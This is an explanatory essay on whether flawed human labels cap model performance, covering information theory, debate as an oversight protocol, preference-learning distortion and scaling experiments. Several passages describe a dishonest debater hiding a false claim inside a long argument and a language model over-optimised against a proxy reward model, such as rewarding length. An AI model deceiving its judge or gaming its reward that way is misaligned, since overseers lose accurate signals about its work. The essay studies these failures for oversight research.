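Encryption is the standard example. In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, which consists of two numbers. With the toy key 33 and 3, the sender turns the message 4 into 31, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31 after division by 33. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the secret exponent, 7, and recover the message, because 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33. Real keys use numbers of about 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. The encrypted text and the public key determine the message, so together they contain all the information in it. But an eavesdropper who can't factor the number learns practically nothing about the message until someone decrypts the text.

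Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited observer can get out of a signal. They restrict her to a family 𝒱 of prediction rules, such as all neural networks below a certain size, and define the usable information that X holds about Y as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

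Here f[x](y) is the probability that the rule f assigns to y given x, and ∅ means no input. The formula subtracts the lowest average loss with X from the lowest average loss without it. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information even in simple cases. Suppose a patch has a one-half chance of locking a file and, independently, a one-half chance of unlocking it. The patch is faulty if it does exactly one of the two. Together, the two facts determine whether the patch is faulty, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. An observer limited to logistic regression, which adds up one weight per fact and converts the total into a probability, can use none of that information. Neither fact alone changes the odds of a fault, so the best weights are zero. If a one-line program first checks whether the two facts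 match and gives the regression the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, find two faults with this definition. It limits the time an observer needs to apply a prediction rule, but not the time needed to find one. It also measures only how unpredictable the data remain, while they want to know how much a model has learned. Their alternative looks for the program P that gives the shortest total description of the data X, among programs that run within a time limit T:

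$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)]$$

The length of this program, S_T, is called the epiplexity. It measures how much structure an observer with that much time can extract, while H_T measures what still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string's entropy is at most 256 bits for an observer with unlimited computing power, but close to a million bits for an observer with limited computing power. Its epiplexity is tiny because the limited observer can learn nothing from it.

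Other computations do produce something learnable. Finzi and colleagues updated a row of 64 cells 48 times by a fixed rule, under which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours'. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under one rule the models quickly learned to predict the final row perfectly, and under another they made no progress. Under a third they kept improving with more computation, and learned far more structure than under the other two. In all three cases, the first row and the rule determine the final row, so an observer with unlimited computation would have nothing left to learn.

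Their best-known example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing itself, without studying any human games. The rules and the training procedure fit in a short program, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

However, epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not it is relevant to a given task. A model could learn a great deal about how programs behave without learning which behaviour the developers want.

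### What the inequality still rules out

Xu and colleagues consider the inequality right for communication channels but "less appropriate" for machine learning. The essay *ai cannibalism* goes further and argues that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", partly because a model's past outputs can contain the results of computation that a later model would otherwise have to repeat.

None of this refutes the inequality, which limits mutual information rather than usable information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) illustrates the difference with a search for a single 1 hidden somewhere in a string. With 1,024 equally likely positions, the full string carries 10 bits about where the 1 is. Someone who can inspect only 512 positions finds it half the time and otherwise has 512 candidates left, so she gains 5.5 bits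 on average. More time raises that average toward 10 bits, but never above. According to the paper, this ceiling is little help in judging which of two practical methods is better when both are well below it.

The distance to the ceiling can be large. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing the input can't help an ideal classifier that knows the true distribution. They then study a classifier that has to estimate the centres of two classes from N labelled examples of each. In d dimensions its error rate is approximately

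$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2\mathcal S}+1\right)\frac1N+\frac{d}{4\mathcal S N^2}+1}}\right)$$

where 𝒮 measures how far apart the classes are, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With 𝒮 = 4, ten examples per class and 1,000 dimensions, the error rate is about 30%. Projecting the data onto 100 well-chosen dimensions reduces it to about 10%, although this adds no information about the class. The ideal classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time with or without the projection.

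Nottingham objects in a blog post that such examples get the processing step for free. Someone has to choose it, and the choice can bring in outside information. In one published counterexample to the inequality, the processing consists of subtracting the true mean of a distribution from the data, and an observer who has only the data doesn't know that mean. The objection also applies to Turgeman and Tirer's projection, which a learner can find only with the help of many unlabelled examples. It works less well for RSA, where the public key already determines the method of decryption and only the time to carry it out is missing. (Nottingham, who has no training in the field, expresses high uncertainty about the argument.)

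The text of a patch determines whether it has a bug, so the ceiling for the patches is higher than the bottleneck argument assumes. The proof treats the labeller's noiseless verdict as fixed at 0.557 bits, but that figure depends on how much work goes into the verdict. If a tool or a longer look helped her find more of the bugs visible in the text, her verdicts could carry up to 0.971 bits each without violating the inequality.

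### Working out a rule and choosing between rules

Computation can't reveal which of two rules the developers meant. Imagine a version of chess with the same moves in which the player who gets checkmated wins. AlphaZero could become strong at either game through self-play, but no amount of self-play would reveal which one the developers wanted. Someone has to specify the game, which takes only one bit of information.

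Usable information doesn't change this, because Xu and colleagues prove that it is zero whenever two variables are independent. Given the patches, the labeller's verdicts are independent of whether the developers want "no bugs" or "no bugs that she would find", and so is anything a computer derives from those verdicts. The derived result therefore has zero usable information about which one the developers want, for every family of prediction rules, including ones that nobody could run.

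Turgeman and Tirer's projection has the same limit. Their two classes have opposite centres and are equally common, so unlabelled examples can reveal the line on which both centres lie, but labels are needed to determine which centre belongs to which class.

Often, though, the labels do determine the rule, and the difficulty is finding it. Suppose a patch has 1,000 yes-or-no features and is good if it has an even number of the features in some secret subset. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes 1,000 bits. With 20% random flips, each label carries at most 0.278 bits, and somewhat more than 3,600 labels would be enough for a learner with unlimited computation. No known method finds the subset from that many labels in a reasonable time. Random errors can therefore make a rule impractical to find even though a learner could average them out in principle, and in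 such cases the learner needs more computation or a better algorithm.

### Self-training that sharpens a judgement

A model that trains on its own outputs is a natural test, because nothing new comes in from outside. With P_t for the model's parameters after t rounds, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to such a loop:

$$I(f^*;P_{t+1}) \le I(f^*;P_t)$$

Each round can preserve the model's information about the target or lose some of it, but performance can still improve. One method, often called sharpening, has the model answer each question many times and then trains it to give its most common answer straight away.

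Suppose that on 80% of questions, 60% of a model's samples are right. On the other 20%, only 30% are right, and the remaining 70% all give the same wrong answer. A single sample is then right 54% of the time. After sharpening, the model is right on 80% of questions, though it has learned nothing about the world. On the hard questions its accuracy has dropped from 30% to zero, so repeated sampling no longer finds the right answer.

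The same happens with the two standards for patches. A model that gives 60% of its weight to "no bugs" and 40% to the weaker standard rejects patches with hidden bugs 60% of the time, and after sharpening it rejects all of them. If the weights are reversed, it passes all of them after sharpening.

So *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* is too strict when it concludes that synthetic data help only if training includes an independent judge, such as a program that tests code. Training needs a judge to add new information, but it can raise the model's score without one on questions where the model already favors the right answer. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws this distinction more carefully. An agent can replace its own program with a much better one without gaining outside information, but an answer it looked up elsewhere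 still counts as external, even if the agent wrote the code that fetched it.

A person who intervenes in the loop is also an outside source of information. *ai cannibalism* points out that someone who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits.

### Searching over every possible labelling

With unlimited computation, developers might try to replace most labels with brute-force search. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) analyses this idea. Given a small set A with trusted labels and a large set B with none, a computer tries every possible labelling of B, trains a model on each, and keeps the labelling whose model makes the fewest mistakes on A.

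With n unlabelled examples there are 2ⁿ labellings. A machine that could train and test a trillion models a second would need about 40 billion years to try every labelling of 100 patches. Each additional patch doubles the time, whereas a faster machine only divides it by a constant. Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, would reduce the steps to about 2^(n/2). At the same speed, 100 patches would take about 19 minutes, but 200 would again take 40 billion years. Makrehchi concludes that people still have to define the classes and provide a seed set of labels.

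The conclusion is right, but there is a stronger argument for it than running time. Even if the search finished instantly, it could leave many labellings tied. If A contains 20 labelled patches and B contains 100 unlabelled ones, the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of B lead to at most 2²⁰ different sets of predictions on A, so on average at least 2⁸⁰ labellings tie for each set. If A happens to contain no hidden bugs, the labelling that follows "no bugs" can tie with the one that follows the labeller's weaker standard, and no further search can separate them.

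The running time matters less in practice, because 2ⁿ is a worst case for an unguided search. Wen and colleagues' method from the previous section also searches over labellings, and it finishes because nearly all of them are implausible under a pretrained model. Makrehchi allows for such shortcuts, which he calls structure. But they depend on what the model learned in pretraining, and the method failed when the target was one person's private taste in poems.

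### Debate before a limited judge

Debate uses computation to improve a human judge's verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, the judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can attack it.

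Complexity theory gives an idealised measure of how much advisers could extend the range of questions a judge can settle. Suppose the amount of work she can do grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, she can answer the questions in the class P. With one adviser who supplies a short proof for her to check, she can also settle those in NP. With two opposing debaters who argue optimally, she can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

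The reason is that a debate works like a game. Suppose the question is whether a formula with 50 yes-or-no variables can be made true by some value of the first variable, whatever the second is, with some value of the third, and so on. Checking every case means going through 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. In a debate, the side that answers "yes" chooses the odd-numbered variables and its opponent chooses the even-numbered ones, taking turns in order. The judge only has to put the 50 chosen values into the formula and see whether it is true. The side with the correct answer can always win, whatever the other side chooses.

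A debater could reveal a hidden bug in the same way. If two requests to a server each take 20 steps, the steps can interleave in about 138 billion orders, and perhaps only a few of them corrupt the data. The labeller can't check them all, but she can follow one that a debater points out. The debater adds no information that the code doesn't already contain, as long as the code determines how the requests behave.

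Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image chose the six pixels.

The complexity result assumes perfect play, which may take far more computation than any real debater has. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into many steps, one of which is wrong, when neither side can tell which. The honest debater may know that the claim is false but can't show where the argument fails. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras describe a version of debate that mitigates the problem. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each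 of them is. If an argument has 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps fail independently, the chance that they all hold is only 37%, so the estimator can dispute the conclusion without finding the mistake.

The paper proves that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The guarantee requires arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the answer to the main one. It also requires the judge to be right about the simplest claims. In any version of debate, someone still has to choose the question. If the labeller doesn't count a crash under heavy load as a fault, a debater who proves that the patch will crash won't change her verdict.

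### Judgements that experts dispute

Early attempts to help human judges with AI had mixed results. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a test of an AI critic trained to point out bugs. People judging whether code was correct without running it did somewhat better with the critic's help, but the difference was within the margin of error. In another experiment, one model learned to write correct solutions to school maths problems and another learned to write convincing wrong ones, while a small model tried to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. People with 45 seconds per problem got better at judging the solutions as training went on. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell.

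In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) doubt that debate and similar methods will work for questions that, unlike school maths, lack answers everyone accepts. Their concern is "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about a more capable one. The methods break a question into parts and assume that a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. But some parts of a fuzzy question are also matters of judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the methods still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

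They also object that the errors in different parts are correlated. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false whatever the papers find, and they provide no evidence when it is false, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5%. That is roughly fifty times as high, even though no single paper contains a mistake. A judge who checks the papers one at a time could approve all ten without noticing the higher risk. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine parts whose errors are correlated.

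## Limits set by the model, and limits set by model and label format together

On the architectural view, a trained model may keep making mistakes even without flawed supervision. The model may be unable to represent the right rule, its way of generating text may let errors build up, or training may fail to find the best settings available to it. These causes can produce errors even when the labels are perfect, whereas the bottleneck claim is about the difference between the labels and the target.

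### Errors that come from the model

Not every limit on language models is architectural. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that each task has a reliability ceiling

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where X is the prompt and Y is the output the user wants. Suppose a user could want any of 16 equally likely functions, and the prompt narrows these down to four. The prompt then supplies 2 of the 4 bits needed, so R\* is 0.5, and even an ideal model picks the right function only a quarter of the time. The proof applies the data-processing inequality to the chain from prompt to output, and it holds for any architecture and any size. The ceiling is therefore an informational limit, but the prompt sets it, not the labeller. Majumdar divides the missing information into a part that more context could supply, such as a clarification from the user, and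 a subjective part that has no definite value. For the patches the ceiling is 1, because the text of a patch determines whether it is correct.

Other parts of the same paper do concern the model. One is a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens (a token is a word or part of a word):

$$\mathcal L(N,D) \approx \max\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}},\ \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right) + H(Y\mid X)$$

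The constants a and b depend on the mix of tasks. If the model is too small, the term with N is larger, and more data makes no difference. But this term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so scale removes this kind of limit.

Generation is a harder problem. A language model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. Suppose each token has a probability of at least ε of making the output unacceptable. Under Majumdar's assumptions, an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). At ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. A better model can lower ε, except for the part that comes from ambiguity in the task.

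The proof assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier error. That fits a poem better than a long chain of reasoning, in which a model can go back and correct a wrong step. Majumdar also claims that errors spread less in code than in poetry, but the mathematics doesn't establish this. It shows only that the extra degradation in code is at most exponential in the length, which by the paper's own remarks is true of any text.

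Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that training methods can also impose limits, because methods that only reweight a base model's outputs make undesired behaviour less likely without removing it. This follows from the formula for the ideal result of preference training, in which the factor e^(r/τ) is never zero. The remaining probability can still be tiny, depending on the labels. If a good answer scores 10τ higher than a bad one, training reduces the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by a factor of about 22,000. But if the labeller misses a bug in the bad answer and scores the two equally, training doesn't reduce those odds at all.

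### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can find out whether the model or the labels cause an error by improving each in turn while holding the other fixed. They have to measure the error against the latent target, not against the labeller's verdicts, and they need enough labels to rule out sampling error as a cause.

| Change | If the labels set the limit | If the model sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
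| Better model, same labels | Error stops falling at the same floor for every model | Error keeps falling |
| Better labels, same model | Floor drops | Error hardly changes |

A network that trains from scratch on the labeller's verdicts, and is large enough to learn any rule, is still wrong about the 10% of patches with hidden bugs, and a larger network would be too. Replacing the labeller with someone who runs each patch under load reduces the error to zero. A network too small to compute how two requests interleave would gain nothing from the new labels unless it were made larger.

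The two defects can also occur together. If the labeller misses the hidden bugs and the network is too small to detect them, fixing only one defect doesn't help, and someone who tried this would wrongly conclude that the defect they fixed didn't matter.

The effect of capacity is harder to isolate in pretrained models. A larger pretrained model usually contains more information as well as having more capacity, so if it makes fewer mistakes with the same labels, the extra information may be the reason. Keeping the pretraining data fixed reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a larger model retains more of the same text.

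### A case where either change is enough

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe an error that disappears if developers improve either the model or the labels. They assume that a model acquires a fixed set of skills in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which skill to use for which query. This simplification has some empirical support. For instance, reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, which suggests that the model already had the skill.

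In their model, the network first turns a query into an internal representation and then chooses a skill on the basis of that representation. It has to treat queries with the same representation alike. Their example has three queries, three skills and only one representation, so the model must use the same skill for everything. The following values fit the example:

| Query | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
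|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

C is the best single skill because it does well on every query, but it never comes first. Standard preference training amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the model learns to use A. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) find that direct preference optimisation follows the same rule.

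No method could solve this from comparisons alone. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, every comparison would come out the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. Ratings would distinguish the two cases. A model that can tell the queries apart would also solve the problem, because it needs to know only which skill ranks first on each query.

| | Trained on comparisons | Trained on ratings |
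|---|---|---|
| One skill for all queries | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Best skill for each query | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Replacing the comparisons with ratings would recover 0.6, while keeping the comparisons and improving the routing would recover the full 1.0. The 0.6 can be blamed on either the labels or the model, because it is lost only when poor routing and comparisons occur together. The other 0.4 is due to the model alone, since no labels can help a model that has to use one skill for everything.

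### How large the loss can get

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by its distortion, a term from voting theory that here means the value of the best model training could have produced divided by the value of the model it did produce. They prove that for any pretrained model with m skills, and any method that learns from comparisons, some objective leads to a distortion of at least a constant times √m. This holds even if the method has unlimited computation and can request unlimited noiseless comparisons as it goes along. The result requires only that there be far more queries than skills or representations.

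The proof sorts the queries into groups that the model can't separate, so that each representation contains about the same mix of groups. Suppose there are 100 skills and ten groups, and each group's queries rank a different skill first. Whatever the model learns from these rankings, for any representation it uses at least one of those ten skills no more than a tenth of the time. Suppose also that, for the group that ranks this neglected skill first, the skill has a value of 1 and every other skill has a value of 0, while for the other nine groups every skill has a value of about 0.01. Using the neglected skill every time would give an average value of 0.109 per query, nearly six times the model's maximum of 0.019. The model can't avoid this loss because the rankings don't show which group depends on its top-ranked skill.

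A more general version of the bound shows how the loss depends on routing:

$$\text{distortion} \ge c\cdot\min\left\{\sqrt m,\ \frac{|Q|}{\sqrt{|Q|\,(\log|\Phi|+|Z|)}+|Z|}\right\}$$

Q is the set of queries, Z is the set of representations, Φ is the set of ways the model could learn to assign queries to representations, and c is a constant. With 100 skills, a million queries, 1,000 representations and log|Φ| = 9,000, both terms in the brackets are about 10. If there are as many representations as queries, the second term falls below 1. The bound then allows a distortion of 1, which means no loss.

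Scale could therefore make the problem better or worse. A larger model could lose more performance if it acquires more skills without learning to route between them, but less if it gets better at routing. The theorem also covers only the worst case. Every training method does badly on some objective, but real objectives may be much easier.

According to Zhao and colleagues, reasoning is a real case of the problem. A model that often goes back to check its work is like skill C, because it does well across many problems but wastes time on the easy ones. They analysed how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved a set of problems and found that the vast majority of its backtracking was unnecessary. They then generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in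 a substantial majority of cases. This is only indirect evidence that comparisons discourage careful reasoning, because the annotator was a language model and it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers. They also didn't train a model on these preferences to see whether its reasoning got worse.

### Ratings, ties and informative noise

Zhao and colleagues suggest adding some ratings to the comparisons. They cite a result from voting theory that about log² m ratings per voter reduce the distortion to a constant, however large m is. Here, queries take the place of voters, and m is the number of skills. With 1,024 skills, log² m is 100 in base 2, compared with 523,776 possible pairs. But the ratings have to reflect true value, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design and calibrate them.

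A cheaper option is to have labellers declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example, C would then tie with A on the first two queries and with B on the third. It would beat the remaining skill each time, so it would win overall. This works only if a coarse distinction between good and bad answers is enough for the task.

There is also an argument that comparisons already contain the missing information, because people's choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer A to C only 52.5% of the time on query 1, where A is better by 0.1, but prefer C to A 69% of the time on query 3, where C is better by 0.8. A learner can infer the size of each difference from these frequencies and work out that C is better overall. Earlier work proved that preference training can find the best policy under assumptions like these.

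Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can check whether real noise follows such a rule, and that a learner would have to know the rule in advance. They also prove that some rules don't help. If people choose between two answers with probability proportional to each answer's value, they pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.5 two-thirds of the time, and they pick one worth 0.01 over one worth 0.005 just as often. The frequencies show the ratio of the values but not how much the query matters. Under this rule, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to m.

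Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise a similar objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats these improvements as equally large, although the medical one matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 ratings. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer.

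Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the ratings and another on plain choices. The first predicted new ratings with 56% less squared error. If choices already conveyed the strength of people's preferences, the difference should have been small. But the test was to predict ratings, which favours the model trained on them, and the ratings may not measure true value, since nobody actually paid. The medical example is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on how accurate the ratings are.

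### Disagreement between people

Even if each person's noise follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, mixing comparisons from different people can hide how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population whose members value answers differently, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many comparisons from one person would reveal that person's values, up to a constant. With only one comparison from each person, however, no method can guarantee a distortion below

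$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers, even with an unlimited number of people. β measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more.

Suppose β is 5, and 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no one can tell from the data which answer is special, although its average value is 2.5 times that of any other. The minority's preference is 50 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of a choice only about 20 times as far from one half, because that probability can't exceed 1. The distortion is the ratio of 50 to 20, or about 2.5.

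This partly supports the argument from noise. When people always choose the answer they value more, the worst-case distortion grows with the number of answers, but here the best method's distortion depends only on β.

That best method is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in an average comparison. Its distortion matches the bound exactly. Standard preference training can do about twice as badly when β is large, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β if the model also has to stay close to its starting point. Part of the loss under standard training therefore comes from the method, and developers could avoid that part without changing the labels.

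A model can do better still if it can distinguish between users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, which amounts to routing by user instead of by query. Suppose half the users want one answer, half want another, and each group gets nothing from the other's choice. Any single policy for everyone achieves an average value of one half, but a model that answers according to each user's group achieves 1.

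When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the distortion for that group approaches 1 if the limit on drifting from the starting model allows that answer. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The model needs to know users' groups both in training and in use. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, Gölz and colleagues' bound still applies.

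### What the format of a label leaves out

In the cases above, a better model could make up for the label format. But sometimes the format leaves out a fact the developers want to know, and a larger model trained on the same labels can't recover it.

Suppose people split evenly between two answers. Each person may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or everyone may find the two impossible to compare. Developers would average out the noise in the first case, personalise the model in the second and ask further questions in the third. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, because such choices reveal only the average preference. Asking the same person twice would identify firm disagreement, since people with firm views repeat their own answers but disagree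 with each other half the time. An option to abstain would show how many have no preference.

Forced choices between pairs also don't reveal which preferences are correlated. Imagine two red buses run by different companies and one blue bus, with people evenly split on every pair. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each is the first choice of a third of the people. If the red buses are nearly interchangeable, half choose the blue bus and a quarter choose each red one. The pairwise votes are the same in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a standard model of correlated preferences, comparisons of two options can't determine the correlations, but asking for the best of three can.

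Category labels involve a similar choice. A hard label names one class, such as "dog", while a soft label spreads probability over several, such as dog, wolf and coyote. In *On the informativeness of supervision signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2023) compare such formats using information theory and over a million crowdsourced image annotations. They find that hard labels are a sensible choice when data is plentiful. Richer labels, which cost more to collect, are more useful when examples are few or the model will face unfamiliar kinds of input.

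Many hard labels can together approximate a soft label. If 70% of annotators call an animal a dog, about 340 hard labels are enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. This works only if annotators' answers vary with their uncertainty. If every annotator thinks a dog is the most likely option and reports only that, every label is "dog" and the learner gets no information about their uncertainty.

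A soft label can't convey what the labeller doesn't know. If developers asked the labeller in the patch example how confident she was, she would give a patch with a hidden bug the same score as a sound one.

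## Experiments on scale and errors in human feedback

To test for an error floor, researchers need a target they can check without asking the labellers, such as whether a program passes a thorough set of tests. If the floor exists, error on that target levels off as they scale up, then falls when they improve only the labels.

It is hard to tell whether a model's error is levelling off or still falling slowly. Suppose the error is 20% with 1,000 labels, 16% with 10,000 and 13.6% with 100,000. These figures fit a curve that flattens out at 10%, the floor in the patch example. But if each tenfold increase in labels removed a fifth of the remaining errors, the last figure would be 12.8% and the error would keep falling towards zero. Telling 13.6% from 12.8% with reasonable confidence takes about 7,000 test cases, even if the other two figures are exact.

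A real plateau may also have causes other than information missing from the labels. The reward model may be too small to learn what the labels contain, or may have been trained on too few of them, in which case a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind will help. Or the language model may have been optimised so hard against the reward model that it learned to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, in which case stopping earlier will help. Missing information is the likely cause only if none of these changes helps and better labels do.

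### The experiments behind the theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez writes that his experiments show a persistent error floor when human labels are the only supervision. The experiments can't show this, because he never varies model size on a task with a known target.

His tests on real preference data check reward models against held-out human choices, so they reward a model for copying the labellers' blind spots. Accuracy also kept rising with more data. The following results are for RoBERTa-base, the largest of his three reward models:

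| Training pairs | Human labels only | Mixed with TinyLlama's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 34.9% | 38.4% |
| 4,000 | 39.7% | 40.9% |
| 8,000 | 44.4% | 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 45.7% | 46.5% |

Across the three models, human labels alone beat human labels mixed with an auxiliary signal from TinyLlama, a small language model, in 4 of 12 comparisons.

More strangely, every figure is below 50%. Missing information can lower accuracy to chance on this test, but not below it. Reversing every verdict would have given about 65% accuracy for the model trained on 2,000 pairs, but only about 54% after training on 16,000. The below-chance results suggest a fault in the experiment, perhaps in how the pairs were matched to their labels. Flipping 40% of the training labels also lowered the smallest model's accuracy by just one percentage point, from 39.9% to 38.9%, so it can't have been learning much from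 the labels.

In a synthetic task with a known target, a measure of alignment error rises from 0.329 to 5.197 as the weight on the human signal goes from 0 to 1, but accuracy at picking the better option only falls from 51.0% to 49.3%. Accuracy is near chance even when the human signal has no weight, so the task is a poor guide to how much relying on human labels hurts performance.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the human score picks the correct one of two solutions 69.6% of the time. Rodriguez Dominguez adds the answer key as a second signal, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and accuracy rises to 100%. If α is the weight on the human score, a wrong solution can win only when the human score favours it by more than (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.75 that margin is one third and accuracy is 86.8%, and at α = 0.5 the margin is 1 and accuracy is 98.3%. These accuracies only reflect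 how often the human score is wrong by that much. The 69.6% is a single measurement, and a larger reward model or more labels might have raised it.

HumanEval, a set of programming problems, gives an odder result. The human score comes from a model of programming style, which picks the working program 48.1% of the time. The answer key picks it every time, yet an equal mixture of the two also scores 48.1%. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to his rescaling of the scores, which he says removed the answer key's variation within each pair. But rescaling can't make a 1 and a 0 equal. If he rescaled each pair separately, both signals would become +1 and −1, and an equal mixture would tie whenever they disagreed. Counting those ties as failures would reproduce the style model's score exactly.

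### Optimising an imperfect reward model

Other researchers have studied scale in a more controlled way by replacing the human labeller with a model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

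They did this in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has drifted from the original. The gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

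where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain is gone when d reaches 5. With β = 0.1, the peak is twice as high and comes twice as late. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation.

Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

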